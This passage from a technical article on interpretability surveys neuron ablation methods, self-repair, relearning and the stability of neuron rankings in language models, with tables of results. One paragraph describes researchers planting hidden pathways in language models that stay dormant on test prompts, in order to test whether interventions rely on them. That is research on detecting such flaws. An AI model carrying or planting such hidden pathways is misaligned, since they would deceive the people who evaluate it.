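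Other comparisons found small differences between zero and mean ablation. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores on a set of school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, each with an uncertainty of about six points. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examined neurons in models that score other models' answers. It favors using zero ablation for language models, and found that results varied more with mean ablation.

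A user can get some idea of whether zero and mean ablation will give different results by checking each neuron's average activation and spread beforehand. The results should be similar if the average is small compared with the spread, but may differ greatly if it is large, as in the example with 3.9 and 4.1.

#### Peak ablation

The mean can also be a value that the neuron almost never outputs, such as a mean near 0 for a neuron whose activations are usually near −2 or +2. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) proposed using the most common value instead. The method sorts a neuron's recorded activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin. The result depends somewhat on bin width, and a neuron with two equally common values has no single most common value.

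They tested peak ablation on randomly chosen "attention neurons", which are the values just before an attention block's output matrix. The table shows how often each model's top prediction was correct. RoBERTa fills in missing words, and ViT classifies images.

| Model, share ablated | Unmodified | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9–27.0% |
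| Mistral 7B, 90% | 60.1% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 9.5% | 1.0–7.4% |
| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1–24.8% |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11.2% | 2.3–7.6% |
| ViT, 50% | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did the least damage in Mistral and in OPT, another text generator, but it beat mean ablation by only a point or two in Mistral. In RoBERTa, the order reversed when the researchers ablated 90% of the neurons. In ViT, the differences between peak, mean and zero ablation were smaller than the variation between runs. Resampling did badly partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens, machine-written text or random pixels. Activations from ordinary texts might have done less damage.

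The researchers chose attention neurons because most of them have activations spread evenly around zero. Many MLP neurons don't, so the results may not apply to MLP neurons. The least harmful ablation value also isn't always the most informative. To find out whether the model depends on a neuron's constant offset, a user has to remove that offset, even if this does more damage.

### Activations that never occur together

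Replacing a neuron's activation with one it often has can still produce a combination of activations that never normally occurs. For example, suppose two neurons' activations always stay within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). One text gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's activation from the first text into a run on the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, at a distance of 1.41 from the centre, even though each value is normal for its neuron.

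Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that repeatedly patching single coordinates eventually produces combinations of values outside the normal range, for almost any shape of that range. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the neurons' axes, because it contains every combination of individually normal values. Researchers call this the out-of-distribution problem because the model has to process internal states outside the distribution that its training produced.

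No choice of constant avoids the problem completely. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine a neuron's activation, so nearly any change creates an unnatural combination of activations. Grant and colleagues call this departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. If an edit made GPT-2 write "he" after "The nurse said that" through such a pathway, the experiment would provide little evidence about how GPT-2 normally chooses pronouns.

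In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could respond when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which interventions had depended on them.

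A natural check is to measure how far the altered activations are from the nearest normal ones. On pronoun choice, this did worse than guessing (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), because interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than those that succeeded properly. It worked much better to force later neurons back into their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappeared. This second check reached an AUROC of at least 0.82 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their activations was unusual.

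The problem seems to be rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons being outside their normal ranges. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen stopped a search method from using the directions that carried the real signal, and about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity. These figures are only a rough guide to neuron tools, because Liu and Chen altered whole residual-stream vectors rather than MLP neurons and their check can miss unusual combinations of neuron activity.

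### Scaling up, down and below zero

Scaling by a factor α changes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream by a simple amount:

```
new activation        = α * a
change in the stream  = (α - 1) * a * v
```

Doubling an activation moves the stream as far as zero ablation does, but in the opposite direction. Multiplying it by −1 moves the stream twice as far as zero ablation, in the same direction. In the example where the activation is 4.1, a factor of 0.5 lowers the score by 6.15, a factor of 2 raises it by 12.3, and a factor of −1 lowers it by 24.6.

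Most of these changes come from the constant offset. To scale only the part that varies, a tool can multiply the distance from the mean m:

```
new activation = m + α * (a - m)
```

Multiplying the activation's deviation from its mean by 2 raises the activation from 4.1 to 4.2 and the score by 0.3. A factor of 0 is the same as mean ablation. Tools should show which formula they use, since "double the neuron" can change the score by 12.3 if it means doubling the activation itself, or by 0.3 if it means doubling the deviation.

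Scaling can't activate a neuron whose activation is zero. Gated neurons can have negative activations, so doubling a neuron's activation strengthens its push towards "she" on some texts and towards "he" on others. To shift the prediction in the same direction on every text, the user has to add a constant to the activation or set it to a fixed value.

Results from scaling a neuron by a large factor are hard to interpret. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiplied features by up to 15, which moves the residual stream 14 times as far as zero ablation does. The next block normalises the stream by rescaling the whole vector to a standard length, so if one neuron's contribution is much larger than everything else, the rest of the information shrinks almost to nothing. The output may then change dramatically because the model has lost most of its information about the text, even if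 it doesn't normally rely on that neuron.

It helps to test several scaling factors near 1 before trying larger ones. If the target changes steadily as the factor goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the neuron affects it within a moderate range. If the target doesn't change until the factor reaches 10, the result mainly shows how the model behaves in an unusual state. Comparing the scaled activations with the recorded ones is more precise than relying on the factor alone, because doubling may keep one neuron within its normal range but push another past any recorded value.

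### Many neurons and many token positions

The gap between zero and mean ablation can grow as more neurons are ablated. If 100 neurons like the one in the example all add to the same score but vary independently, their offsets add up to 1,200, so zero ablation lowers the score by about that much. Their variations partly cancel, so mean ablation typically changes the score by only about 3. The offset is therefore 400 times as large as the typical variation for the group, compared with 40 times for one neuron. The gap would be smaller if the offsets had different signs, because they would partly cancel too.

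The effects of ablating individual neurons don't simply add up. Amjad and colleagues found that ablating neurons together often did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as happens when neurons can replace each other. But ablating more neurons can also make little difference. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) zeroed the top-ranked neurons for an emotion in every layer, at the last token only. Most of the drop in the model's internal signal for that emotion came from the first two to four neurons per layer, and increasing the number to 128 added little.

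Ablating many neurons can damage a model regardless of what those neurons do. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the 1% of neurons with the highest average activation lowered performance on medical tasks by 20%, and zeroing 5% lowered it by 62.6%. The researchers conclude that a small subset of neurons carries important medical information, but zeroing the most active neurons might harm any task. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), zeroing close to 10% of all neurons at random reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy to zero on all four benchmarks. That study counts units in the attention matrices as neurons too, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

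The user also has to decide how to choose replacement activations for a group of neurons. Resampling preserves the relationships within the group if all the new activations come from the same text, but not if each comes from a different one. If the user replaces activations with optimal constants, the constants have to be fitted jointly, because the best value for one neuron depends on which others the user ablates.

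Ablating 20 neurons at every position in a 500-token text replaces 10,000 activations, compared with 20 at a single position. Li and Janson leave the first position unchanged because it holds the same start token in every prompt, and attention heads may read from it when no other token stands out. Many models also have massive activations there. Zeroing a neuron at the first position could make it look essential to every task if it helps produce those activations.

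Mean ablation can use a different mean for each position. Li and Janson calculated these means from 20,000 prompts, but pooled the positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt because separate means fail near the end of the longest prompts. If only one prompt reaches a position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so the ablation changes nothing.

The details of an ablation can change a conclusion. Miller and colleagues retested a published GPT-2 circuit that chooses between two names. In the original test, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference with everything else ablated. Other reasonable choices of replacement value, token positions and connections gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean activation.

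### Useful defaults and what to report

A sensible default is to run both mean and zero ablation and show the results side by side, along with each neuron's mean and spread. The mean should come from the user's own prompts, with a separate mean for each position where there are enough prompts. The tool should leave the start token unchanged unless the user asks, and offer counterfactual ablation when the user has matched prompts. Optimal ablation takes extra training, so it is better suited to checking a small final selection than to ranking every neuron. For scaling, the tool could test factors from 0 to 2 and warn the user when an activation leaves its recorded range.

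Running a second type of ablation also shows whether a finding depends on the type used first. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation for this reason, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation.

Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure precisely. For a neuron experiment, a complete record could look like this:

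```
neurons      20 MLP neurons in layers 12 to 18, listed in a file
replacement  mean at each position, from 2,000 job-title prompts
positions    all except the start token
input        original prompts, with the listed neurons ablated
measure      average logit difference, then percentage change
also run     zero ablation
control      20 random neurons, same number in each layer, 100 draws
```

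The order of the steps in the "measure" line affects the result. Suppose an ablation reduces the logit difference from 10 to 9 on one prompt and from 0.1 to −0.9 on another. Averaging the logit differences first gives a fall from 5.05 to 4.05, or about 20%. Calculating the percentages first gives falls of 10% and 1,000%, which average 505%.

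## What an ablation result says about a neuron's function

Suppose an analyst zeroes 20 neurons and a model's score on arithmetic problems falls from 90% to 40%. This does not show that those neurons do arithmetic, because they may only provide something that arithmetic depends on, as electrical power does for a computer. If the score had stayed at 90%, the neurons might still be involved in arithmetic, because other neurons could make up for their loss, just as an aircraft with two engines can keep flying when one fails.

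### Removing a few units can break everything

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest sets of units whose removal makes a language model fail completely. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their outputs changed. They then zeroed the units in that order, adding one at a time, until perplexity on a short Wikipedia passage had risen at least tenfold. This took three units in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and seven in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Zeroing the same units also broke related versions of both models, as perplexity on 1,000 samples from Wikipedia shows:

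| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7 | 4.35 | 33,289,073 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7 | 4.25 | 21,410,523 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.54 | 3,850,230 |

When researchers ablated seven neurons in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 44% to zero. Its scores for programming, science questions, factual knowledge and following instructions also fell to zero. The model could no longer write anything coherent, and when asked for the capital of France, it produced a row of backslashes. The drop in its mathematics score therefore doesn't show that the seven neurons are specific to mathematics, though a researcher who had run only that test might have concluded that they were.

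A random control would not have prevented this mistake. Qin and colleagues zeroed up to 1,000 random units in the same models, and perplexity rose only gradually. The critical units therefore matter far more than random ones, but they affect everything the model does.

Most of these units are outputs of the down-projection, so each is one dimension of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, not an MLP neuron as defined here. The paper's headline figure is three neurons out of more than 1.1 billion, but that total also includes much more than MLP neurons, since Qwen2.5-72B has about 2.4 million of them.

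The critical units may be the source of the massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B, since ranking units by how much they change under noise tends to select units with large outputs. Qin and colleagues argue that their units are not "scale outliers", because the collapse was the same with 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. That test rules out rounding errors as the cause, but the model could still depend on a few very large values.

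Their scaling experiment fits this explanation. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, multiplying the seven units by 0.5 raised perplexity only from 5.5 to 6.1, while multiplying them by 0.3 raised it to 2,194 and zeroing them raised it to 3.9 million. Multiplying them by −1 moves the residual stream twice as far as zeroing them does, yet it raised perplexity only to 26. Perhaps later layers depend on the values in these dimensions being very large, and much less on their sign.

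In another experiment, the researchers zeroed units in the gate and up projections, which has the same effect as zeroing the activations of the corresponding MLP neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked of these units raised perplexity from 13.5 to 498. Zeroing just four critical units in the same model raised it much further, to 386,563.

### Rosetta neurons and layer-matched controls

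Some MLP neurons also appear to matter much more than others in the same layers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* studies Rosetta neurons, whose activations closely follow those of a neuron in a separately trained model. To find them, the researchers ran two models on the same ten million tokens and kept the pairs in which each neuron was the other's closest match. When they compared Pythia-160M with GPT-2, they found that 2,672 of Pythia's 36,864 neurons were Rosetta neurons.

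The researchers zeroed all 2,672 Rosetta neurons and measured perplexity on the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. They also zeroed five random sets of other neurons, each with the same number of neurons in each layer as the Rosetta set. Zeroing the Rosetta neurons raised perplexity far more, and because the sets were matched by layer, the difference can't be due to the neurons' depth.

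Many Rosetta neurons respond to something narrow, such as a particular programming language, so it would still be wrong to infer that they share a general function. Zeroing thousands of specialised neurons can raise average perplexity on mixed text, just as zeroing a few general-purpose ones can. Measuring the damage separately for each neuron and each type of text would help distinguish these possibilities.

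### Neurons with several functions

A neuron can contribute both to the task an analyst tests and to others the analyst never thinks of testing. The same study gives an example of how easily this could happen. The researchers picked two neurons from layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B, one of them a Rosetta neuron. For each neuron, a language model had labelled the most strongly activating texts as JavaScript. The researchers then used each neuron's average activation to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in six programming languages.

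They scored the selections with F1, which is high only if a selection contains most of the right items and few wrong ones. The Rosetta neuron scored 0.98. The other neuron scored 0.09, hardly better than the 0.06 for random selection, because it also responded to PHP and other code for websites. If an analyst ablated this second neuron and tested the model only on JavaScript, a drop in performance would seem to confirm the label, and the analyst would miss any damage to the model's performance on PHP.

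Unselective neurons may make up a growing share of larger models. The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many Rosetta neurons. By the study's measures, Rosetta neurons also become more selective in larger models, while the rest remain unselective.

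One proposal for reducing side effects is to change a neuron only within part of its activation range. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually between 1 and 2 after job titles and between 4 and 6 in text about ships. To study its effect on pronouns, an analyst could ablate it only when its activation is in the lower range:

```
if 1 <= a <= 2:
    new activation = 0
else:
    new activation = a
```

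Ordinary zero ablation would also disturb the text about ships, but this version leaves most of it unchanged. This works only if the two ranges don't overlap. If job titles gave activations from 1 to 4 and ships from 3 to 6, every cut-off would either miss some job titles or affect some text about ships. A third subject could also produce activations between 1 and 2, so the analyst needs to choose the range using one set of texts and check it on another that covers many subjects. The rule also creates an artificial jump, because it changes an activation of 1.99 to 0 but leaves 2.01 as it is.

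Narrowing an intervention makes its effects more specific, but a drop in performance is still not enough to identify what the neuron does. If ablating a neuron changes the pronoun the model chooses for a job title, the neuron might hold the association between that job and a gender, or it might only help the model recognise that the word is a job title.

### When an ablation changes nothing

Qin and colleagues also tested every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct:

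| Number of units zeroed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

An analyst who ablated the units one at a time would have dismissed all four as unimportant. Their importance appears only when she ablates them together, as in the earlier example of two neurons that can replace each other.

This kind of backup is called redundancy when the remaining units keep doing what they did before the ablation. Later parts of the model may also change their outputs in response to the ablation and make up for some of the loss, which is called self-repair.

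McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete played. For each prompt, they ablated every attention and MLP layer in turn at the last token, using the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements. They compared two measures of a layer's importance to the model's top answer:

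```
direct effect = fall in the answer's logit when all later layers
                keep their original outputs
total effect  = fall in the answer's logit when later layers
                can respond to the ablation
```

The total effect should normally be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer also removes information that later layers use. In most layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed more to the correct answer after the researchers ablated attention layer 18. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

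Late MLP layers also reduced the damage. They normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less. After ablations in the middle layers, where self-repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if an attention layer directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball", ablating it might lower the logit by only 0.6, because changes in later layers restore the other 1.4.

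A ranking by ablation would therefore greatly understate how much the layer contributes to "baseball" in the intact model. Early layers, by contrast, have large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act by supplying information to later layers.

It isn't clear why models repair themselves, since nobody ablates their layers in ordinary use. An earlier hypothesis was that they learn to do so from training with dropout, but Chinchilla repairs itself and was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with such failures.

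These experiments ablated whole layers, so the 70% figure isn't an estimate for single neurons. Compensation was roughly proportional to the direct effect in the middle layers, which suggests that smaller ablations might trigger it too, but the researchers didn't test this. An analyst can check for compensation by measuring a neuron's effect twice, once with the later layers running normally and once with their outputs fixed at their original values. If the effect is much larger with the later layers fixed, the model is probably compensating. This comparison works only at the last token, because neurons at earlier positions have no direct effect on the answer.

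### Models that relearn what they have lost

Self-repair happens within a single run, without any change to the weights. A model can also recover a lost ability through further training. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained three small language models to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then used the difference-of-means method in NeuroX to rank neurons, again meaning dimensions of layer outputs, by their association with place names. They removed the top-ranked half of all the neurons and retrained the models on the same task.

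In DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, removing neurons lowered the F1 score for marking names from 0.937 to 0.034. Retraining raised it to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight. The layer with the largest share of neurons strongly associated with place names was the last one before the removal and layer 4 of 6 after retraining. One neuron had originally responded most to a mixed set of words, including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After eight passes, it responded most to "Maltese" and "Malaysian", followed by "Bronze" and "Egyptian", so it had come to respond to more place-related words while keeping some of its earlier pattern.

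The large drop in DistilBERT is weak evidence that the removed neurons were special, because removing half of a model's neurons would damage almost any ability. In DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, Lo and colleagues also removed a random half of the neurons as a control. This lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, a larger drop than the one from 0.434 to 0.385 after removing the half most associated with place names. They say they expected the random result, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the neurons they selected were the most important.

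The models recovered the concept because the retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, which taught it to them again. The experiment shows that other neurons can learn the concept from such examples, but not that those neurons already handled it before the removal, or that it would return after training on an unrelated task. Still, a developer who permanently deletes neurons to remove a behaviour should test for that behaviour again after any further training.

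### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Instead of saying that neurons "perform" a task, researchers can make three more precise claims, each of which needs its own experiment:

| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | The model does the task worse without these neurons | Ablate them and compare the damage with that from matched random neurons |
| Sufficient | The model can still do the task when only these neurons respond normally to the input | Ablate all the other neurons |
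| Specific | These neurons matter much more for this task than for others | Ablate them and test other tasks as well |

None of the claims implies the others. The critical units in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct are necessary for mathematics, but they aren't specific to it. Either of two interchangeable neurons may be sufficient without being necessary. If ablating neurons changes nothing, that shows only that they weren't necessary for the tested prompts with the chosen replacement value.

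Sufficiency also depends on which other components are still running, such as the attention blocks in Arora and colleagues' test of subject-verb agreement. Their experiment with the single neuron that could switch "Austin" to "Texas" supports the weaker claim that the neuron can influence that choice. It doesn't show that the neuron could produce the answer without the other neurons.

Even neurons that pass all three tests may not do what their label suggests. For example, neurons that only relay digits to the neurons that add them could be necessary for arithmetic and irrelevant to everything else. Finding out what neurons compute requires changing their activations in controlled ways and checking whether the model's answer changes as predicted. If a neuron represents the second number in a sum, for instance, replacing its activation on 12 + 5 with its activation on 12 + 6 should change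 the answer from 17 to 18.

### Specific neurons that change from example to example

Two studies from 2026 measured specificity across many tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* covers five models, each with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, choosing the right name in a sentence, answering questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions.

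For each task, the researchers scored the model's units on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They then zeroed the circuit and tested the model on 200 new examples. They did this separately for MLP neurons and for larger components, meaning attention heads and whole MLP blocks. They calculated two measures:

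```
necessity       = (accuracy with random units ablated
                   - accuracy with the circuit ablated)
                  / original accuracy

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit
                  - average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits
```

For example, suppose a model gets 80% of additions right. Its accuracy falls to 72% when researchers ablate random units, 32% when they ablate the addition circuit, and an average of 60% when they ablate the other tasks' circuits. Necessity is then (72 − 32) / 80 = 0.5, and the specificity gap is (80 − 32) − (80 − 60) = 28 points. A circuit that every task needed equally could have high necessity, but its specificity gap would be about zero.

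The researchers also measured consistency, the share of an example's top units that belong to the task's circuit. The table shows the average specificity gap and the median consistency for two scoring methods:

| Units | Scoring method | Specificity gap | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 points | 78.4% |
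| MLP neurons | Integrated gradients | 29.4 points | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 points | 4.5% |

With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own components did barely more damage than ablating another task's. The circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six included the same 14 MLP blocks, half the model's total. Each block contains 8,192 neurons, so different tasks can rely on different neurons in the same block. This would explain why the neuron circuits were much more specific.

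But very few neurons mattered consistently. The top 10% of neurons in Llama-3.2-3B is about 23,000. At 3.9% consistency, only about 900 of them would belong to the task's circuit, and the rest would vary too much between examples. When the researchers required neurons to appear in 85% of the examples instead of 50%, the circuits almost disappeared. Calling the neurons in a circuit "the addition neurons" would therefore be misleading, even if ablating them damages addition most, because they are only a small part of what the model uses for any particular sum.

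Integrated gradients and RelP also chose largely different neurons for the same task, with an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.16 between their circuits. Both kinds of circuit were specific on average, so passing the specificity test doesn't show that an analyst has found the only relevant set of neurons, or the best one.

Sparse autoencoder features didn't solve the problem. The researchers tested them only in Gemma 2 2B, where feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

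An ablation that does no damage is hard to interpret. For example, ablating the neuron circuit for choosing the right name left accuracy on that task unchanged. The task may depend mainly on attention heads, as earlier research on GPT-2 suggests. The important neurons may also differ so much between examples that few of them were included in the circuit.

The random controls in this study matched the number and type of units but not their layers, so the neuron circuits' necessity scores could partly reflect the sensitivity of particular layers. The specificity gap is less prone to this problem because it compares circuits that the researchers selected in the same way for different tasks.

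### Neurons for language and for kinds of reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* tests specificity in larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The researchers sorted 46 tasks into four domains, based on brain networks that neuroscientists have identified: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "65 + 16 =" and "86 + 16 =". They used attribution patching to score the MLP neurons at the last token and selected the top 0.1% (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model).

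They then ablated the neurons selected for one task while the model worked on a different task, giving each neuron the activation it would have had on the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they belonged to different domains.

This is a harder test than a comparison with random neurons, because the neurons from other domains also rank at the top for some task. It also differs from the test in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which ablates a task's own neurons. Here the damage has to carry over to a task that played no part in selecting the neurons. The results varied considerably between domains:

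| Domain of the ablated neurons | Number of tasks | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The overall figure of 25.9% mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks make up 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. Giving each domain equal weight lowers the average to about 19%. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where ablating one task's neurons usually did little harm to the other tasks in the domain.

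The models' written output is consistent with the numerical results. After the researchers ablated language neurons, the models could still mostly reason but made grammatical mistakes. After they ablated physical-reasoning neurons, the models wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. An analyst could not have told these failures apart from accuracy alone.

Some of the specificity may come from how the researchers wrote the tasks. Seven of the nine physical-reasoning tasks use the same layout, with two solved examples before the question, and several arithmetic tasks present the same kinds of sums in digits and in words. A neuron that helps the model follow a particular layout could therefore look like a neuron for physical reasoning. The researchers addressed a related concern, that tasks in a domain share vocabulary, by repeating the analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve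 the reasoning tasks. They found that language separated from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning didn't separate from each other. Shared vocabulary alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The comparison is less informative about layout, because larger models learn much better from solved examples in a prompt.

The two studies' findings also differ on how many neurons related tasks share. In the smaller models, the neuron circuits for addition and logic hardly overlapped, while the study of larger models found that arithmetic, logic and code share many neurons. Model size could explain the difference, but so could how each study selected neurons. The study of smaller models kept only neurons that ranked highly in at least half of the examples, whereas the study of larger models added up each neuron's scores over all the examples, so a neuron could qualify by having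 a large effect on just a few of them.

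## Testing whether a ranking can be relied on

A ranking tool always returns a list, even when its input is noise. To find out whether the list is any use, a user can test four separate properties:

| Property | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank stability | The ranking hardly changes with new data or a new random seed | Rank the neurons on two samples and compare the lists |
| Causal validity | Intervening on highly ranked neurons has the effect their rank implies | Ablate the top-ranked neurons, the bottom-ranked ones and matched random ones |
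| Specificity | The intervention leaves other behaviour alone | Measure the change on other tasks |
| Transfer | The result holds for other data, or the method works on other models | Repeat the intervention on a different kind of prompt, and the whole analysis on another model |

A ranking can pass one test and fail another. For example, sorting neurons by index number gives the same list every time, so the ranking is perfectly stable, but it doesn't show which neurons matter.

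### Stability and chance overlap

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 if they have the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Jaccard overlap compares only the sets that the user takes from each ranking:

```
Spearman = 1 - 6 * (sum of d²) / (N * (N² - 1))
           # d = difference between a neuron's two ranks, no ties
           # N = number of neurons

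Jaccard  = shared / (k1 + k2 - shared)
           # k1, k2 = sizes of the two sets

shared by chance = k1 * k2 / N
```

Spearman correlation gives every neuron equal weight, so it can stay high even when the top of the ranking changes completely. Suppose two rankings of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 neurons are identical, except that places 1 to 100 have swapped with places 101 to 200. The correlation is still above 0.999999999, but the two lists of top 100 neurons have nothing in common. Someone who plans to ablate the top 100 neurons needs to measure how many neurons the two lists share.

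A Jaccard value is hard to interpret without knowing the overlap expected by chance. Two random sets of 100 from BERT's 768 dimensions share about 13 on average, a Jaccard value of 0.07, and three random sets share fewer than two. Antverg and Belinkov used these baselines for their rankings of multilingual BERT. The probeless method's top 100 dimensions for grammatical number in Spanish shared 70 with its top 100 for French, a Jaccard value of 0.54.

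Chance overlap also grows with the share of neurons selected. It is 0.005 for two random sets of 1%, 0.18 for sets of 30% and 0.33 for sets of half the neurons. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tasks in the same domain overlapped 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains when the top 0.05% of neurons were selected, but only 1.4 times as much with the top 5%. The researchers say the ratio fell partly because wider selections include less specialised neurons and partly as an arithmetic result of selecting more neurons.

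Two rankings can also overlap because they favour the same layers. Two random sets of 100 neurons drawn from all of Llama-3.1-8B share 0.02 neurons on average, but two drawn from the same layer share 0.7. A fairer baseline uses random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer as the sets being compared.

#### Agreement between samples

Individual neurons tend to be less stable than larger components. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied two protein language models, which predict missing amino acids in the same way that BERT predicts missing words. They looked for the components that let the models complete a segment that occurs twice in a protein, and ran the search five times with different random seeds. This table counts the components that at least one run selected, and those that at least four runs selected:

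| Model | Component | In at least one run | In at least four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-3 | Attention heads | 180 | 149 (83%) |
| ESM-3 | MLP neurons | 9,461 | 3,394 (36%) |
| ESM-C | Attention heads | 124 | 102 (82%) |
| ESM-C | MLP neurons | 19,233 | 3,510 (18%) |

By a rough calculation, the neurons that appeared in at least four runs made up more than half of a typical run's selection in ESM-3, but less than half in ESM-C. A single run is therefore unreliable for picking out individual neurons. Chance does not explain the recurrence, though. In ESM-3, each run kept about 2.8% of the neurons in each layer, and in five random selections of that size, at most about one neuron would be expected to appear four times. The researchers sensibly analysed only the recurring neurons. They suggest that some of the others matter only for particular proteins.

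The seeds in this study changed the sample of proteins but not the model's training, so the figures don't show whether a retrained model would develop similar neurons. The method's other choices had a fairly small effect. When Pomerants and colleagues altered the proteins in a different way to create the contrasting inputs, they still recovered 83% of the original neurons.

A ranking is usually more reliable when it is based on more data. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, the set of Rosetta neurons became steadily more stable as the researchers increased the text used to match neurons from a thousand tokens to a hundred million. But a larger sample can't remove differences between selection methods. Vankadaru and colleagues used two measures of the same neurons' activity to select neurons for detecting false medical answers. The two top-100 lists shared only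 5 to 10 neurons, depending on the model. Chance alone would give about one, but an analyst who described the neurons on one list would still miss almost all of those on the other.

### An audit of seven ways to score neurons

In July 2026, Eswar and colleagues published the most thorough comparison of stability and causal validity so far. Their units are rows of weight matrices. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of these units, and two thirds are input vectors of MLP neurons.

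The researchers scored every row in seven ways. Four need little computation: random numbers, the average size of the row's weights, Wanda, and the row's mean absolute output, which they call mean activation. Two are attribution methods, LRP and integrated gradients. The seventh is a consensus score, the average of the row's ranks under those two methods.

To measure stability, they computed the scores on 8 short Wikipedia texts and again on 128. To measure validity, they zeroed the 30% of rows with the lowest scores and, separately, the 30% with the highest, without any retraining. A good ranking should make the first edit fairly harmless and the second disastrous. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before any edit:

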